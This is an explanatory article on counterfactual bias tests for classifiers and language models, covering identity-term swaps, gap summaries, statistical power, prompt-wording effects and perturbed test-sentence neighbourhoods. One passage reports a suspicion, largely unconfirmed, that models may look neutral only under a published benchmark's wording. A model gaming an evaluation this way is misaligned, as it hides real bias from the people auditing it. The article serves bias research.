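# Detecting bias in language models with counterfactual perturbation tests beyond the test set

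## What does a counterfactual bias test measure?

A counterfactual bias test measures how much a language model's output changes when an identity term in the input is replaced. An identity term is a word or name that signals a person's group, so the tester might change "he" to "she" or swap one nationality or first name for another. The model runs on both versions of the text. Because the rest of the text stays the same, any difference in output comes from the edit or from randomness in the model. Researchers first ran such tests on programs that rate the emotion in tweets or filter abusive comments. They now also run them on large language models acting as recruiters, loan officers and triage nurses.

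### What the model puts out

The simplest case is a classifier, a program that sorts texts into fixed categories. A sentiment classifier for film reviews estimates the probability that a review is positive and labels it "positive" if that probability is above a threshold, usually 0.5. A tester can therefore compare either the probabilities or the labels for the original and altered reviews. The probability can change without changing the label, as when it falls from 0.99 to 0.93.

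A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random. Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Unsaid*, stress that any single answer is one of a great many the model could have given, so comparing just two answers can mislead. They replace "She" in "She decided to work as" with a series of male names and compare the probabilities of what follows. Other testers make the model choose between fixed answers, such as yes or no to a loan application, so that it acts as a kind of classifier.

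Free text is the output closest to how people use these models, and the hardest to score. In *SCOPE*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) built 120,640 pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. In a small demonstration, they compared the paired answers by length and shared words. Both measures are crude. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that two answers can give the same advice in different words, or read equally well but differ in what they assume about the reader. They had other language models judge the paired answers on substance, tone, assumed ability and uncalled-for remarks about identity. One of their training methods did well on forced-choice tests but fell far behind on these judgements, so a small gap in yes/no answers is weak evidence about free text.

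The texts often come from a test set, a fixed collection of examples that developers hold back from training and normally use to measure the model's accuracy on material it has not seen. A bias tester can swap the identity terms in these examples and ignore the correct labels, because the test compares two outputs of the same model.

### Making the swap

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, write a pair of terms as p = (p₁, p₂), for instance (he, she), and the edited text as x ⊕ p. They use only sentences in which the first term occurs exactly once, which avoids most of the substitution problems that arise in longer texts. English "her" corresponds to "him" in "I saw her" and to "his" in "her film", so a simple lookup table gets some sentences wrong. Changing "black" to "white" makes sense in "a black actor" but not in "Black Friday". Sometimes more than one word has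 to change, as in the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", which Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) give in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) uses a language model to edit medical texts. The model is instructed to swap pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male", the "28F" shorthand of Reddit posts, and nouns such as "mother" and "wife", while copying all the medical content exactly. First names need more care because they signal several things at once. In *EQUITRIAGE*, a test of language models on emergency-department cases, Young and Matthews (2026) chose each replacement name from the same racial group as the original, so that changing the gender would not also change the implied race.

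### One gap, four summaries

For a model f, a text x and a pair of terms p, the counterfactual gap is

F(x; p) = f(x ⊕ p) − f(x),

the output after the swap minus the output before it. With probabilities the gap lies between −1 and 1. With final answers coded as 0 and 1 it can only be −1, 0 or 1.

When a collection mixes texts about men with texts about women, always subtracting the original text's result from the swapped text's result can hide a bias. A steady preference for one gender makes the difference positive for texts about one gender and negative for texts about the other, so the differences cancel out in the average. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which concerns language models standing in for survey respondents, avoids this by setting the sign of each difference according to the direction of the swap, so that a positive value always means a move towards the same group.

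Here are four invented sentences with invented probabilities of "positive" from a sentiment classifier, all swapped from "he" to "she".

| Sentence before the swap | With "he" | With "she" | Gap | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is superb in every scene. | 0.99 | 0.93 | −0.06 | −2.01 |
| The script is thin, but he keeps it moving. | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| He plays the detective as a tired clerk. | 0.46 | 0.58 | +0.12 | +0.48 |
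| He ruins an already dull comedy. | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −1.69 |

The signed mean, the plain average of the gaps, is +0.01. By this measure, the classifier hardly reacts to gender and slightly favours "she". The absolute mean, which drops the minus signs before averaging, is 0.08. It reflects the classifier's reaction to every one of these swaps, but not which gender each reaction favours. Because it cannot fall below zero, random variation in the outputs pushes it up, whereas such variation tends to cancel out in the signed mean.

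The flip rate is the share of texts on which the final answer changes. At a threshold of 0.5, only the detective sentence crosses the threshold, so the flip rate is 25%, and the flip favours "she". At 0.95, the flip rate is still 25%, but only the sentence about the superb actor crosses the threshold, and the flip goes against "she".

The last column uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a small change in probability near 0 or 1 can be a large change in the odds. For example, the fall from 0.99 to 0.93 takes the odds of "positive" from 99 to 1 down to about 13 to 1. The average log-odds shift over the four sentences is −0.74, which roughly halves the odds. The log-odds therefore show a clear tilt against "she", while the signed mean of the probabilities showed a faint tilt towards "she", and both calculations are correct. Changes in the middle of the probability range matter more to someone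 who uses the raw scores to decide borderline cases, while changes near 0 and 1 matter more to someone who acts only on very confident scores.

Published results show similar disagreements. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) reports average differences of 0.03 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, among the systems with a statistically significant tilt, but single pairs of sentences differed by as much as 0.34. In the tests by Young and Matthews, Nemotron-3-Super had a much higher flip rate than DeepSeek-V3.1, but DeepSeek had the stronger directional bias. Nemotron changed its urgency rating on 43.8% of gender-swapped pairs, with the changes split almost equally between the two directions. DeepSeek changed its rating on only 12.0% of pairs, but in those pairs it gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as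 the man.

Whether a model counts as biased therefore depends on the rule the tester applies to the gaps. Zhang and colleagues count a model as unbiased on a pair of terms if the mean signed gap is about zero, so the invented classifier would probably pass. Garg and colleagues' formal definition is much stricter, since it requires the absolute gap to stay within some tolerance on every text. With a tolerance of 0.05, all four sentences fail.

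### Where the test came from

Counterfactual comparisons reached machine learning through causal models. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defined a decision as fair to a person if it would be the same had that person belonged to a different group. The paper's new step was to use an explicit causal model to work out what else would differ. In one of its examples, an insurer charges more for red cars. Members of one racial group are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to have accidents. Changing a driver's race in the causal model also changes the likely colour of the car, and therefore the price, so the insurer's rule is unfair even though it does not use race.

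A word swap changes nothing else in the text. Replacing a first name on a CV leaves the school, the hobbies and the gaps in employment as they were, so a model that penalises those gaps could pass a name-swap test while still disadvantaging women. Garg and colleagues present this narrowness as partly an advantage. Social scientists dispute whether it makes sense to change a person's race and hold everything else fixed, while changing a word in a text is well defined.

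The text version took shape over about two years:

- Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, slotted identity terms into toxic and harmless template sentences, 77,000 in all, so that they could compare a toxicity classifier's errors term by term. Their classifier had given high toxicity scores to statements such as "I am a gay man".
- Kiritchenko and Mohammad turned templates into a shared benchmark of 8,640 sentences and ran it on 219 systems at once. Depending on the task, 75% to 86% of the systems gave consistently higher scores to one gender.
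- Garg and colleagues joined word swaps to the counterfactual definition of fairness and applied them to real comments as well as templates. Their toxicity classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02.
- Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, put the names of well-known people into naturally occurring comments, with no need for labelled data, and reported the direction of the shifts separately from their spread.

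Zhang and colleagues later extended the swap to each test sentence's neighbourhood, the many natural-sounding sentences that differ from it by a few words.

### A shift in output and an unfair output

All these measurements concern bias in a descriptive sense, which *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) defines as a systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute of the input. Whether the shift is unfair is a normative question that the size of the gap does not settle. In the paper's hiring test, QwQ-32B chose to interview applicants 4.0 percentage points more often when the CV showed stronger Spanish, and 3.5 points more often when the name suggested a Black applicant. Although the two gaps are nearly the same size, favouring Spanish speakers might be quite reasonable for some jobs, while most people would want a very good reason for favouring applicants of any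 race.

The same counterfactual gap can also have different consequences depending on how people use the output. Dixon and colleagues consider a classifier that gives high toxicity scores to any comment with the word "gay". If a website automatically deletes high-scoring comments, the bias harms people who write about being gay. If moderators review high-scoring comments first and then publish the acceptable ones, those people's comments appear sooner than everyone else's. If the site publishes all comments in one batch after review, the bias may not affect any writer.

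Even the descriptive reading needs another check, because a gap could reflect the model's sensitivity to any small edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore compares the output change from gender swaps with a paraphrase baseline, which is the change from rewording a similar share of the text.

### Swaps that should change the answer

Sometimes a gap of zero is a mistake. Suppose a 60-year-old man has trouble urinating and asks a language model for possible causes. An enlarged prostate belongs near the top of the list. If "man" is changed to "woman", the model has to leave it out, since women do not get prostate disease.

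Young and Matthews excluded the plainest cases. They dropped obstetric visits at the start, and later left 22 of their 9,368 cases unpaired because the complaint involved pregnancy or an organ that only one sex has. These exclusions remove patients who could not exist, but not every legitimate difference between the sexes. Lower abdominal pain is possible in a 25-year-old of either sex, but in a woman it could indicate an ectopic pregnancy, which is an emergency. Some changes of rating after a swap may therefore be medically justified. That explanation fits DeepSeek's results poorly, though, because it would mean more urgent ratings for women, and most of the model's changes went in the opposite direction.

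Outside medicine, it is harder to tell which score differences are bias. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" ought to get very different sentiment scores. Garg and colleagues contrast "That's so gay", a common insult, with "That's so straight", which is not one. To limit such cases, they concentrated on comments that human raters had marked as non-toxic. They also found that ignoring the problem led to errors. A classifier they had trained to give nearly equal scores across identity terms missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and in 27 of those the identity term affected whether the comment was toxic.

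Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, test whether models distinguish between groups when they should. For example, the compulsory US draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong. The researchers separate questions of fact like this one from questions of value, such as whether the same insult does more harm to one group than to another.

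Demir and colleagues make that judgement before measuring. They use a policy they developed with domain experts to label each prompt pair as invariant (the answers should match), dependent (the answer needs the demographic information) or agnostic (either is acceptable). They penalise differences only on the invariant pairs. They concede that these labels rest on contestable views about when identity should matter, and they plan to publish the prompt pairs without the scoring rubrics.

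## How can a biased model look unbiased on a standard test set?

A biased model can pass a counterfactual test for two reasons. The model may react to identity only in contexts that the test set does not contain. Or the test sentences may trigger the bias, but the tester estimates it poorly by using too few sentences or summarising the outputs in a way that shrinks the gaps. More sentences of the same kind or a better calculation can correct a poor estimate, but neither will reveal a bias that those sentences do not trigger.

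### Few sentences contain the identity term

A test set may hold thousands of examples, but an identity term can be swapped only in the examples that contain it. Zhang and colleagues also require the term to occur exactly once, which lowers the number further.

Suppose 1,000 film reviews yield 12 usable sentences. Suppose also that, over all reviews of this kind, changing "he" to "she" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between sentences. The average change across 12 sentences then has a standard error of 0.10/√12, or about 0.029, almost as large as the bias itself. The average will be zero or above in about 15% of such samples, and a significance test will miss the bias more than 80% of the time. The tester would need about 90 sentences for an 80% chance of detecting it.

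A standard test set may contain only 12 sentences relevant to a particular bias. If they resemble the other sentences the model will encounter, they can show the bias but give a poor estimate of its size. If all 12 praise actors and the model is biased only in sentences about directors, the test set will not show the bias, and adding another thousand sentences about actors will not help.

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, warned that a measured bias of zero does not establish that a model is unbiased, and calculated how much data is needed to support a claim of bias. In the example, a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. Ethayarajh's method required 11,903 sentences to establish this bias with 95% confidence, about 3.8 times as many as in WinoBias, the largest suitable dataset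 at the time. This estimate is very conservative because the method assumes the largest possible variance. The ordinary normal approximation gives about 1,540 sentences, even for a program that is right only half the time. A counterfactual test can often use even fewer, because it compares each sentence with an altered version of itself, so differences in difficulty between sentences cancel out.

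*Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a protocol for fairness tests in Iraq, requires every report of "no evidence of an effect" to give the smallest effect the test could have detected. With the 100 prompt pairs planned for one part of the test, the smallest detectable effect is an average difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, or 0.32 after allowing for the overlap between pairs from the same template. With 40 pairs, it rises to between 0.45 and 0.52. In the film-review example, 40 pairs would reliably detect a bias only if it were about 0.05 or larger.

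How informative a null result is depends on the setting, and sometimes it shows very little. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five language models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, using names to signal race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They then added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to check what the test could detect. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller one included zero.

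Extra data ruled out a penalty of more than 0.052 rank positions in hiring, which is less than the 0.067 positions that an earlier study of charity decisions had reported for one group. In lending and triage the limits were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty as large as the one in the charity study is still possible there.

### Gaps in opposite directions cancel

Suppose a test set has 60 sentences about nurses, where changing "he" to "she" raises the score by 0.06, and 60 about surgeons, where the same swap lowers it by 0.06. The signed mean of these changes is zero. With 12,000 sentences in the same proportions, the mean would still be zero, with a very narrow margin of error.

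The tester has estimated the overall average well, and the test sentences do contain the bias, but the average is the wrong summary for a model whose preference depends on the occupation. The average also holds only for this mix of sentences. If 90% of the texts a company classified were about surgeons, the average gap would be −0.048.

The mean absolute gap, here 0.06, would suggest bias, but random variation in the outputs can produce such a value too. Separate signed means for nurses and surgeons are more informative, as long as the tester picks the categories before looking at the gaps.

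Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a more formal version of this approach in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They asked Claude 2.0 to make 70 yes/no decisions, from loans to organ transplants, and wrote each question so that "yes" favoured the person concerned. They used regression to estimate the overall effect of each demographic attribute and how far the effect in each decision differed from it. The model was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and less likely to for older people. Combining all of these effects into one score would have hidden many of these differences. Within a single attribute, though, the direction of the effect was fairly consistent. Black subjects almost always did better than white subjects across the 70 decisions, so averaging over decisions probably hid little of the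 race effect.

### Confident predictions squeeze the gap

The same shift in log-odds produces a much smaller change in probability when the model is already confident. For a small shift s, the change in probability is roughly p(1 − p)s, which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero at either end. Here is what a shift of +0.2 does at four starting points:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change |
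|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.550 | +0.050 |
| 0.75 | 0.786 | +0.036 |
| 0.90 | 0.917 | +0.017 |
| 0.99 | 0.992 | +0.002 |

Suppose a model gives 90 clear-cut reviews in a test set a probability of 0.99 and 10 borderline ones a probability of 0.50, and swapping the identity term raises the log-odds of each by 0.2. The average gap in probability is 0.0066. If all 100 reviews were borderline, it would be 0.050. A tester who ignores average gaps below 0.01 would pass the model on the first set and fail it on the second, although the swap shifts the model's log-odds by the same amount in both.

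Using log-odds removes this distortion, and Tamkin and colleagues used them for this kind of data. On their scale, a score of +1.0 moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but moves 0.99 only to about 0.996. The tester still has to assume that the shift on clear-cut sentences resembles the shift on borderline ones. If the model reacts to gender only when it is unsure, a test set of clear-cut reviews won't reveal the bias on any scale. Rounding can also hide the bias. If the software returns probabilities to two decimal places, 0.9918 becomes 0.99 and the gap becomes zero.

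Ratings can bunch together in a similar way. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) asked decision models to rate the intelligence of the residents of places around the world from 0.0 to 9.9. These models give a probability for each label on a list instead of writing text. Such ratings have no factual basis, so an unbiased model should give constant or random ones. Their bias score multiplies the rank correlation between the ratings and local infant mortality (a proxy for poverty), the average spread of the ratings, and the square of the share of questions the model answers.

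On 500 places identified only by coordinates, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a correlation of −0.48, a spread of 0.10 and an answer rate of 0.90, for a score of about −0.04. Another model, Jev-1.14, had −0.75, 0.59 and 1.00, for a score of about −0.44. GPT-6 Luna rates nearly every place at about 5.0, so its score is less than a tenth as large as Jev-1.14's, although its correlation is almost two-thirds as strong. Someone reading its ratings one by one would hardly notice the difference between rich and poor places, but sorting the places by rating would tend to put the poorer ones at the bottom.

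### Final answers leave out shifts that do not cross the threshold

Suppose a model approves a loan when the probability of "yes" is above 0.5, and that changing a man's name to a woman's lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 0.2 on every application. The answer changes only for applications that start between 0.50 and about 0.55. If 3 of 100 applications fall in that range, the flip rate is 3%. If the test contains only very strong and very weak applications, the flip rate is zero, even though the model treats every woman slightly worse. The probabilities show the bias, but a test that records only yes or no misses it.

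Final answers can also exaggerate the model's reaction. If 40 of the 100 applications start just above the threshold, the same small shift produces a flip rate of 40%. Gao and Kreiss (2025) saw something similar in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, where they varied the wording of prompts and recorded which pronouns six open models used for a person. The pronoun choices changed more between wordings than the underlying probabilities did. A flip rate therefore depends on both the size of the model's reaction and the number of cases near the threshold, and the tester needs the probabilities to separate them.

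Testers who can see a model's probabilities can detect a consistent bias before the model has written anything. *Guilt by Association* (2026) measured how mentioning a stereotypically male or female concept changed the log-odds of gendered words in four base models, which have not been trained further to act as assistants. The average shift was in the stereotypical direction for 119 of 124 concepts, even when the text only placed the concept in the scene without connecting it to the person. Assistant models gave the gendered words negligible probabilities at that point in the text, so testers cannot always use this method on the models that people talk to.

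Asking about people separately can hide a preference that appears when the model has to choose between them. If it answers yes to both "Should the school hire Mary?" and "Should the school hire James?", the gap is zero. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with separate questions and with forced choices. In one set of scenarios where being chosen was an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no gap between men and women when it judged them separately, but picked the woman nearly nine times in ten when forced to choose. Qwen3-30B had almost no preference in either format. When the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer, the two formats no longer gave significantly different results.

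A forced choice is better evidence of a preference's direction than of its size, because even a very slight preference can decide every case between two equal candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in their rankings, reasoning that forcing an order on identical applications produces arbitrary answers. Their five models tied the candidates every time the applications differed only in the name. But the models also did so every time only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties are weak evidence about race either way.

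### The test uses one wording

Suppose a tester could ask the same question in five ways, with average gaps of 0.00, −0.06, −0.05, −0.07 and −0.04. The average gap over all five wordings is −0.044, but a test that uses only the first will find no bias, however many names and occupations the tester puts into it. That result applies only to the first wording, but a narrow margin of error makes it look more general.

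Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, showed how much a test's wording could matter for the models of the time. They took published bias templates for four tasks and rewrote them by hand, changing the tense, switching between active and passive, altering the punctuation, using synonyms, or adding phrases that didn't change the main content. A small group of specialists then filtered the rewritten templates by majority vote. All four tests used versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

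- **Sentiment analysis** (7 original templates, 40 rewritten). For each template, the researchers tested whether sentences about men or women got significantly more positive scores. The result changed category for 13 of the 40. Nine went from favouring men to no significant difference, one went from favouring men to favouring women, and three went from no significant difference to favouring men.
- **Natural language inference** (1 original, 3 rewritten). The model decides whether one sentence implies another. From "a doctor bought a car", for instance, nothing follows about whether a man or a woman bought it, so the right answer is "neutral". The difference between female and male sentences in the average probability of "neutral" went from −0.037 to 0.007, a fall of 81% in size. The difference in the share of "neutral" answers changed sign, from −0.114 to 0.175, when the researchers put the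 original template into the passive.
- **Toxicity detection** (5 original, 43 rewritten). The researchers added up how far the error rate for each identity term departed from the overall rate. For harmless text wrongly labelled toxic, the total fell by 25%. For toxic text that the model missed, it rose by 127%.
- **Filling in a missing word** (1 original, 4 rewritten). The researchers counted how many character traits the model associated more strongly with men than with women. For negative traits the share rose from 21% to an average of 55%, an increase of 162%. For positive traits it rose from 22% to 53%.

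In the sentiment results, a biased model looked unbiased on the original template "I made [person] feel [emotion]". That template showed no significant gender difference, but three of its five rewritten versions did. However, some of these changes may be small shifts across the threshold for statistical significance.

The two most quoted figures, the 81% fall and the 162% rise, are also easy to misread. In the missing-word task, an even split would be 50%, so the 162% rise moved the average from a strong female lean to near balance. Individual wordings were still far from balanced: changing "is" to "was" gave 71% for negative traits, and "can be described as" gave 3%. The 81% fall is also an average over widely varying wordings, so it is partly due to cancellation too. Some of the rewritten templates were not close paraphrases, since "is prone to being" does not mean quite the same as "is".

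Templates can also mislead by stating what people usually leave out. English-language writers often mention that a president is Black but seldom that one is white, which linguists call markedness. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024, revised January 2026) tested RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral models on three template datasets. Many of the models mislabelled positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences described someone as white than they did on average across racial groups. The same happened with sentences about African Americans, usually to a smaller degree.

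Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the result reflects how unusual phrases such as "white president" are in the models' training text, rather than real hostility to white people, but they say this hypothesis needs more testing. If it is right, the effect could hide a bias against Black people. Suppose a model wrongly labels as negative 4% of sentences that mention no race and 9% of sentences that mention either "white" or "Black". Swapping "white" for "Black" would show no gap. But writers rarely mention that someone is white, so in ordinary text Black people would face the higher error rate more often. Adding a version with no racial term would reveal the difference. The problem may also be diminishing. The widest difference between racial groups in this error rate, averaged over the datasets, was 0.207 for Llama-2-13B and 0.020 for the newer Llama-3-8B.

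More worryingly, a developer may have trained the model to look neutral on a published test, so that the bias disappears only under that test's wording. Gao and Kreiss found that models used "he" less and "they" more when prompts resembled a gender-bias test, for example by asking for a "gendered pronoun". They think ordinary statistical learning from test-like text could explain this, without the model being aware of the test.

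GPT-6 Luna's near-zero bias scores came from a benchmark whose wording had been public since 2024, so the developer could have tuned the model to that wording. To check, Wongso and colleagues repeated the test on 500 places with four variations: a new introduction, paraphrased topics, a scale from 1 to 5, and a reversed scale. If the model had been tuned this way, the bias should have been weakest under the original wording, but it was not. With coordinates, the correlation between the intelligence ratings and infant mortality was −0.48 under the original wording and between −0.21 and −0.58 under the variations. With place names, it was −0.62 under the original wording, stronger than under any variation.

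The changes mainly affected how often the model refused to answer. With coordinates, refusals rose from 10% under the original wording to 61% under the reversed scale, which makes the reversed-scale results harder to interpret. But the ratings still bunched around the middle across the versions, and this can explain the near-zero scores even if the model was not tuned to the published wording.

Other researchers have also checked for a wording effect and found little. Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their decision questions in several styles, including bullet points and emotional first-person pleas, and the pattern of discrimination in Claude 2.0 remained stable. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tested whether learning a person's demographic group moved a model's decision in a dilemma for or against that person. The imbalance between the two directions persisted in six models under three alternative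 phrasings. Vohra and Ravikiran found that wording changed the difference in ratings between Black and white applicants by −0.01 when they compared ratings of the same applications. Their initial estimate was −0.32, but it was inflated because the Black names in that part of the test had been attached to weaker applications.

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight recent models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, wording each question in five equivalent ways. On average, 10.5% of answers changed at least once across any three wordings, but 6.3% also changed when the researchers asked an identical question three times. Much of the apparent wording effect was therefore ordinary randomness. Even so, each model's overall bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points depending on the wording.

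They also compared two ways of collecting 200 answers per model. When all 200 came from a single template, the score differed from the average over all 360 templates by 10.6 points on average. When the 200 were spread at random over the 360 templates, the error fell to 1.9 points. The templates differed in the task and the model's assigned role as well as in wording, so wording alone does not account for the whole improvement.

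## How is a neighbourhood of test sentences built and measured?

Zhang and colleagues widen a test by generating new sentences. In each test sentence that contains the identity term, called a seed sentence, they replace up to k of the other words with words that fit the context. The resulting sentences form the seed's neighbourhood. The researchers then swap the identity term in each of these sentences and average the gaps in the model's output.

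The replacements come from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in a blank using the words on both sides. Zhang and colleagues give DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, as an example.

### One round by hand

For k = 1, the procedure is:

1. Hide one word of the seed sentence and let the masked model score every word in its vocabulary as a filler. The scores are logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities.
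2. Keep the 20 words with the highest logits, then drop any whose logit is 3 or more below the top one.
3. If the test is about gender, drop gendered words too.
4. Make a new sentence from each remaining word, put the original word back, and move on to the next position.

A logit difference of 3 corresponds to a factor of e³, or about 20, in probability, so a replacement has to be at least about a twentieth as probable as the best one. All 20 words may pass in a position where almost any noun would do, but probably only "of" would pass in "out ___ their depth".

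Take the invented sentence "He gives a dull performance", with "he" and "she" as the pair. Suppose the masked model's logits for the hidden word "dull" are 9.1 for "great", 8.7 for "good", 8.2 for "strong", 7.4 for "fine", 6.9 for "solid", 6.3 for "dull" itself and 5.8 for "poor". The cutoff is 6.1, so "poor" drops out and five new words remain. Here is the whole round, again with invented results:

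| Hidden word | Replacements kept | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| He | none (without it there is nothing to swap) | 0 |
| gives | delivers, offers | 2 |
| a | another ("his" is blocked) | 1 |
| dull | great, good, strong, fine, solid | 5 |
| performance | speech, lecture | 2 |

The block on gendered words prevents the swap from changing who the sentence is about. Without it, "He gives his dull performance" would become "She gives his dull performance", which describes somebody else's performance. But a list of blocked words can be incomplete. One of the paper's sample neighbours changes "a hamfisted romantic comedy" to "a hamfisted lesbian comedy" before swapping "boy" for "girl", which adds a second identity term that may interact with the first.

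For k = 2, the program repeats the round on each new sentence, and for k = 3 it repeats the round once more on the resulting sentences. If the lists of replacements stayed the same, the example would have 10 new sentences after one round, 43 after two and 87 after three. In practice the lists change, because each replacement alters the context for the next one.

Longer sentences have far larger neighbourhoods. A sentence with m replaceable words and r replacements for each has C(m, j) × rʲ variants with exactly j changed words, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j words out of m. With 19 replaceable words and 8 replacements for each, there are 152 sentences with one change, 10,944 with two and 496,128 with three. Zhang and colleagues therefore used only a random sample of the sentences at k = 3. In this example, nearly 98% of the neighbourhood at k = 3 has three changed words,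 so sentences that closely resemble the seed have little effect on the average for k = 3.

The method also never adds or removes a word, so it can replace "performance" with "lecture", but it cannot add a sentence about the speaker's career or place the review inside a conversation.

### The average gap over the neighbourhood

Write S for the set of seed sentences and Nₖ(S) for the union of their neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood bias for a pair of terms p is

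B(p, k) = E[F(x; p)], with x ranging over Nₖ(S),

where E stands for the average and F(x; p) is the signed gap in probability from swapping the term in x. At k = 0 each neighbourhood contains only its seed, so the formula gives the ordinary signed mean on the test set.

Neighbours don't need to keep the seed's meaning, because the test compares each neighbour only with its own gender-swapped version. For example, the seed "He gives a dull performance" can have the neighbour "He gives a great performance", which means the opposite. The test compares this neighbour with "She gives a great performance", and an unbiased sentiment classifier should score the two alike. The swap should not change the right answer for the neighbour, but the construction has no step that checks this.

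The formula gives every sentence equal weight, so seeds with large neighbourhoods dominate the result. Suppose a short seed has 88 sentences in its neighbourhood with an average gap of +0.02, and a long one has 507,225 with an average gap of −0.02. The neighbourhood bias is then almost −0.02. If the tester averaged within each neighbourhood first and then across the two seeds, the result would be zero. Averaging by seed is probably better if the seeds are meant to represent the texts the model will process, since there is no reason for a long review to count thousands of times as much as a short one.

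Changing words also moves many sentences away from the extremes of the probability scale, where a given change in log-odds produces a smaller change in probability. One of the paper's seeds contains the phrase "a lead actor who is out of their depth". The classifier gives it a 5% probability of being positive, and 6% after the swap to "actress". In a neighbour where the actor is "out of creative depth", the same swap raises the probability from 44% to 55%. The second gap is 11 times as large as the first in probability, but only a little over twice as large in log-odds. A neighbourhood can therefore show a much bigger average probability gap than the test set even if swapping the identity term changes the model's log-odds only somewhat more.

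If a word swap measures the wrong thing, adding neighbours only makes the wrong measurement more precise. When Zhang and colleagues changed "gay" to "straight", their film-review classifier's predictions became more negative, the opposite of what Dixon and colleagues' toxicity results might suggest. They traced this to reviews that dismiss a film as "straight to video". Of the training examples containing "straight", 71 were negative and 18 positive. The classifier had probably learned the negative association from a different sense of the word.

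### Searching for one bad case

The same neighbourhoods can also be used to check whether a swap changes the model's answer for any sentence near the seed. This requires searching for the largest absolute gap instead of averaging the signed gaps. Zhang and colleagues ran such a search by swapping synonyms, such as "film" and "movie", which should hardly affect the output of a reliable sentiment classifier.

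For each seed sentence, they chose the synonym pair whose two words got the most different outputs when the classifier scored each word alone. A beam search then looked for a context in which swapping the pair changed the label. Each round made all the one-word changes, kept the 20 sentences whose probabilities before and after the swap were closest to opposite ends of the scale, and started again from those. The search stopped at the first success or after six rounds.

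They ran this on 872 sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences. For four classifiers trained to resist synonym swaps, the table below gives the share of seeds for which each method found a neighbour where the swap changed the label. The exhaustive search tried every neighbour with up to two changed words, and the random method replaced up to six words without using the classifier's output to choose them.

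| Classifier | Beam search, up to 6 words | Exhaustive search, up to 2 words | Random replacement, up to 6 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 88.4% | 81.5% | 18.8% |
| CNN | 96.0% | 91.0% | 22.3% |
| LSTM | 77.5% | 62.9% | 15.2% |
| Transformer | 96.2% | 91.2% | 25.1% |

The CNN, LSTM and Transformer are three neural network designs. The resistance training worked to some extent on the original sentences. One standard attack, which changes words in the test sentence itself until the label changes, succeeded on 62% of sentences for the ordinary CNN but only 23% for the specially trained one. The beam search showed that this resistance didn't extend far beyond the test set, since the sentences it found differed from their seeds by an average of only 1.3 words for the CNN and the Transformer, and 1.8 for the LSTM.

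Some of the synonyms were poor, however, such as "unhealthy" for "bad" and "quarry" for "career". Zhang and colleagues had three people rate each sentence in a random sample of 100 successful cases. On a scale from 1 to 5, the original sentences scored 3.87 for naturalness and the altered ones 3.63. The sentiment stayed the same after the synonym swap in 85% of the original sentences but only 71% of the altered ones. A pair also failed this check if the raters found either sentence neutral, so the remaining 29% are not all real changes of meaning. But in some of them the classifier may have been right to change its answer, in which case the success rates overstate how often it was wrong.

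The naturalness ratings also don't apply to the bias measurements at k = 3, because the rated sentences mostly had one or two changed words, whereas most sentences at k = 3 have three. Even at k = 2, one of the sample neighbours has a lead actor "who storms out of their mind".

The success rate is the share of seeds for which the search finds at least one neighbour whose label changes with the swap. It can therefore be 96% even if the swap changes few labels and the average gap is small. Suppose each seed has 5,000 neighbours and the swap changes the label in one neighbour out of 1,000. If the changes were independent, a complete search would succeed on more than 99% of seeds. The average gap might still be zero, because half of the label changes could go in each direction. The success rate also depends on search effort. For the same LSTM, it is 15.2%, 62.9% or 77.5% depending on the method.

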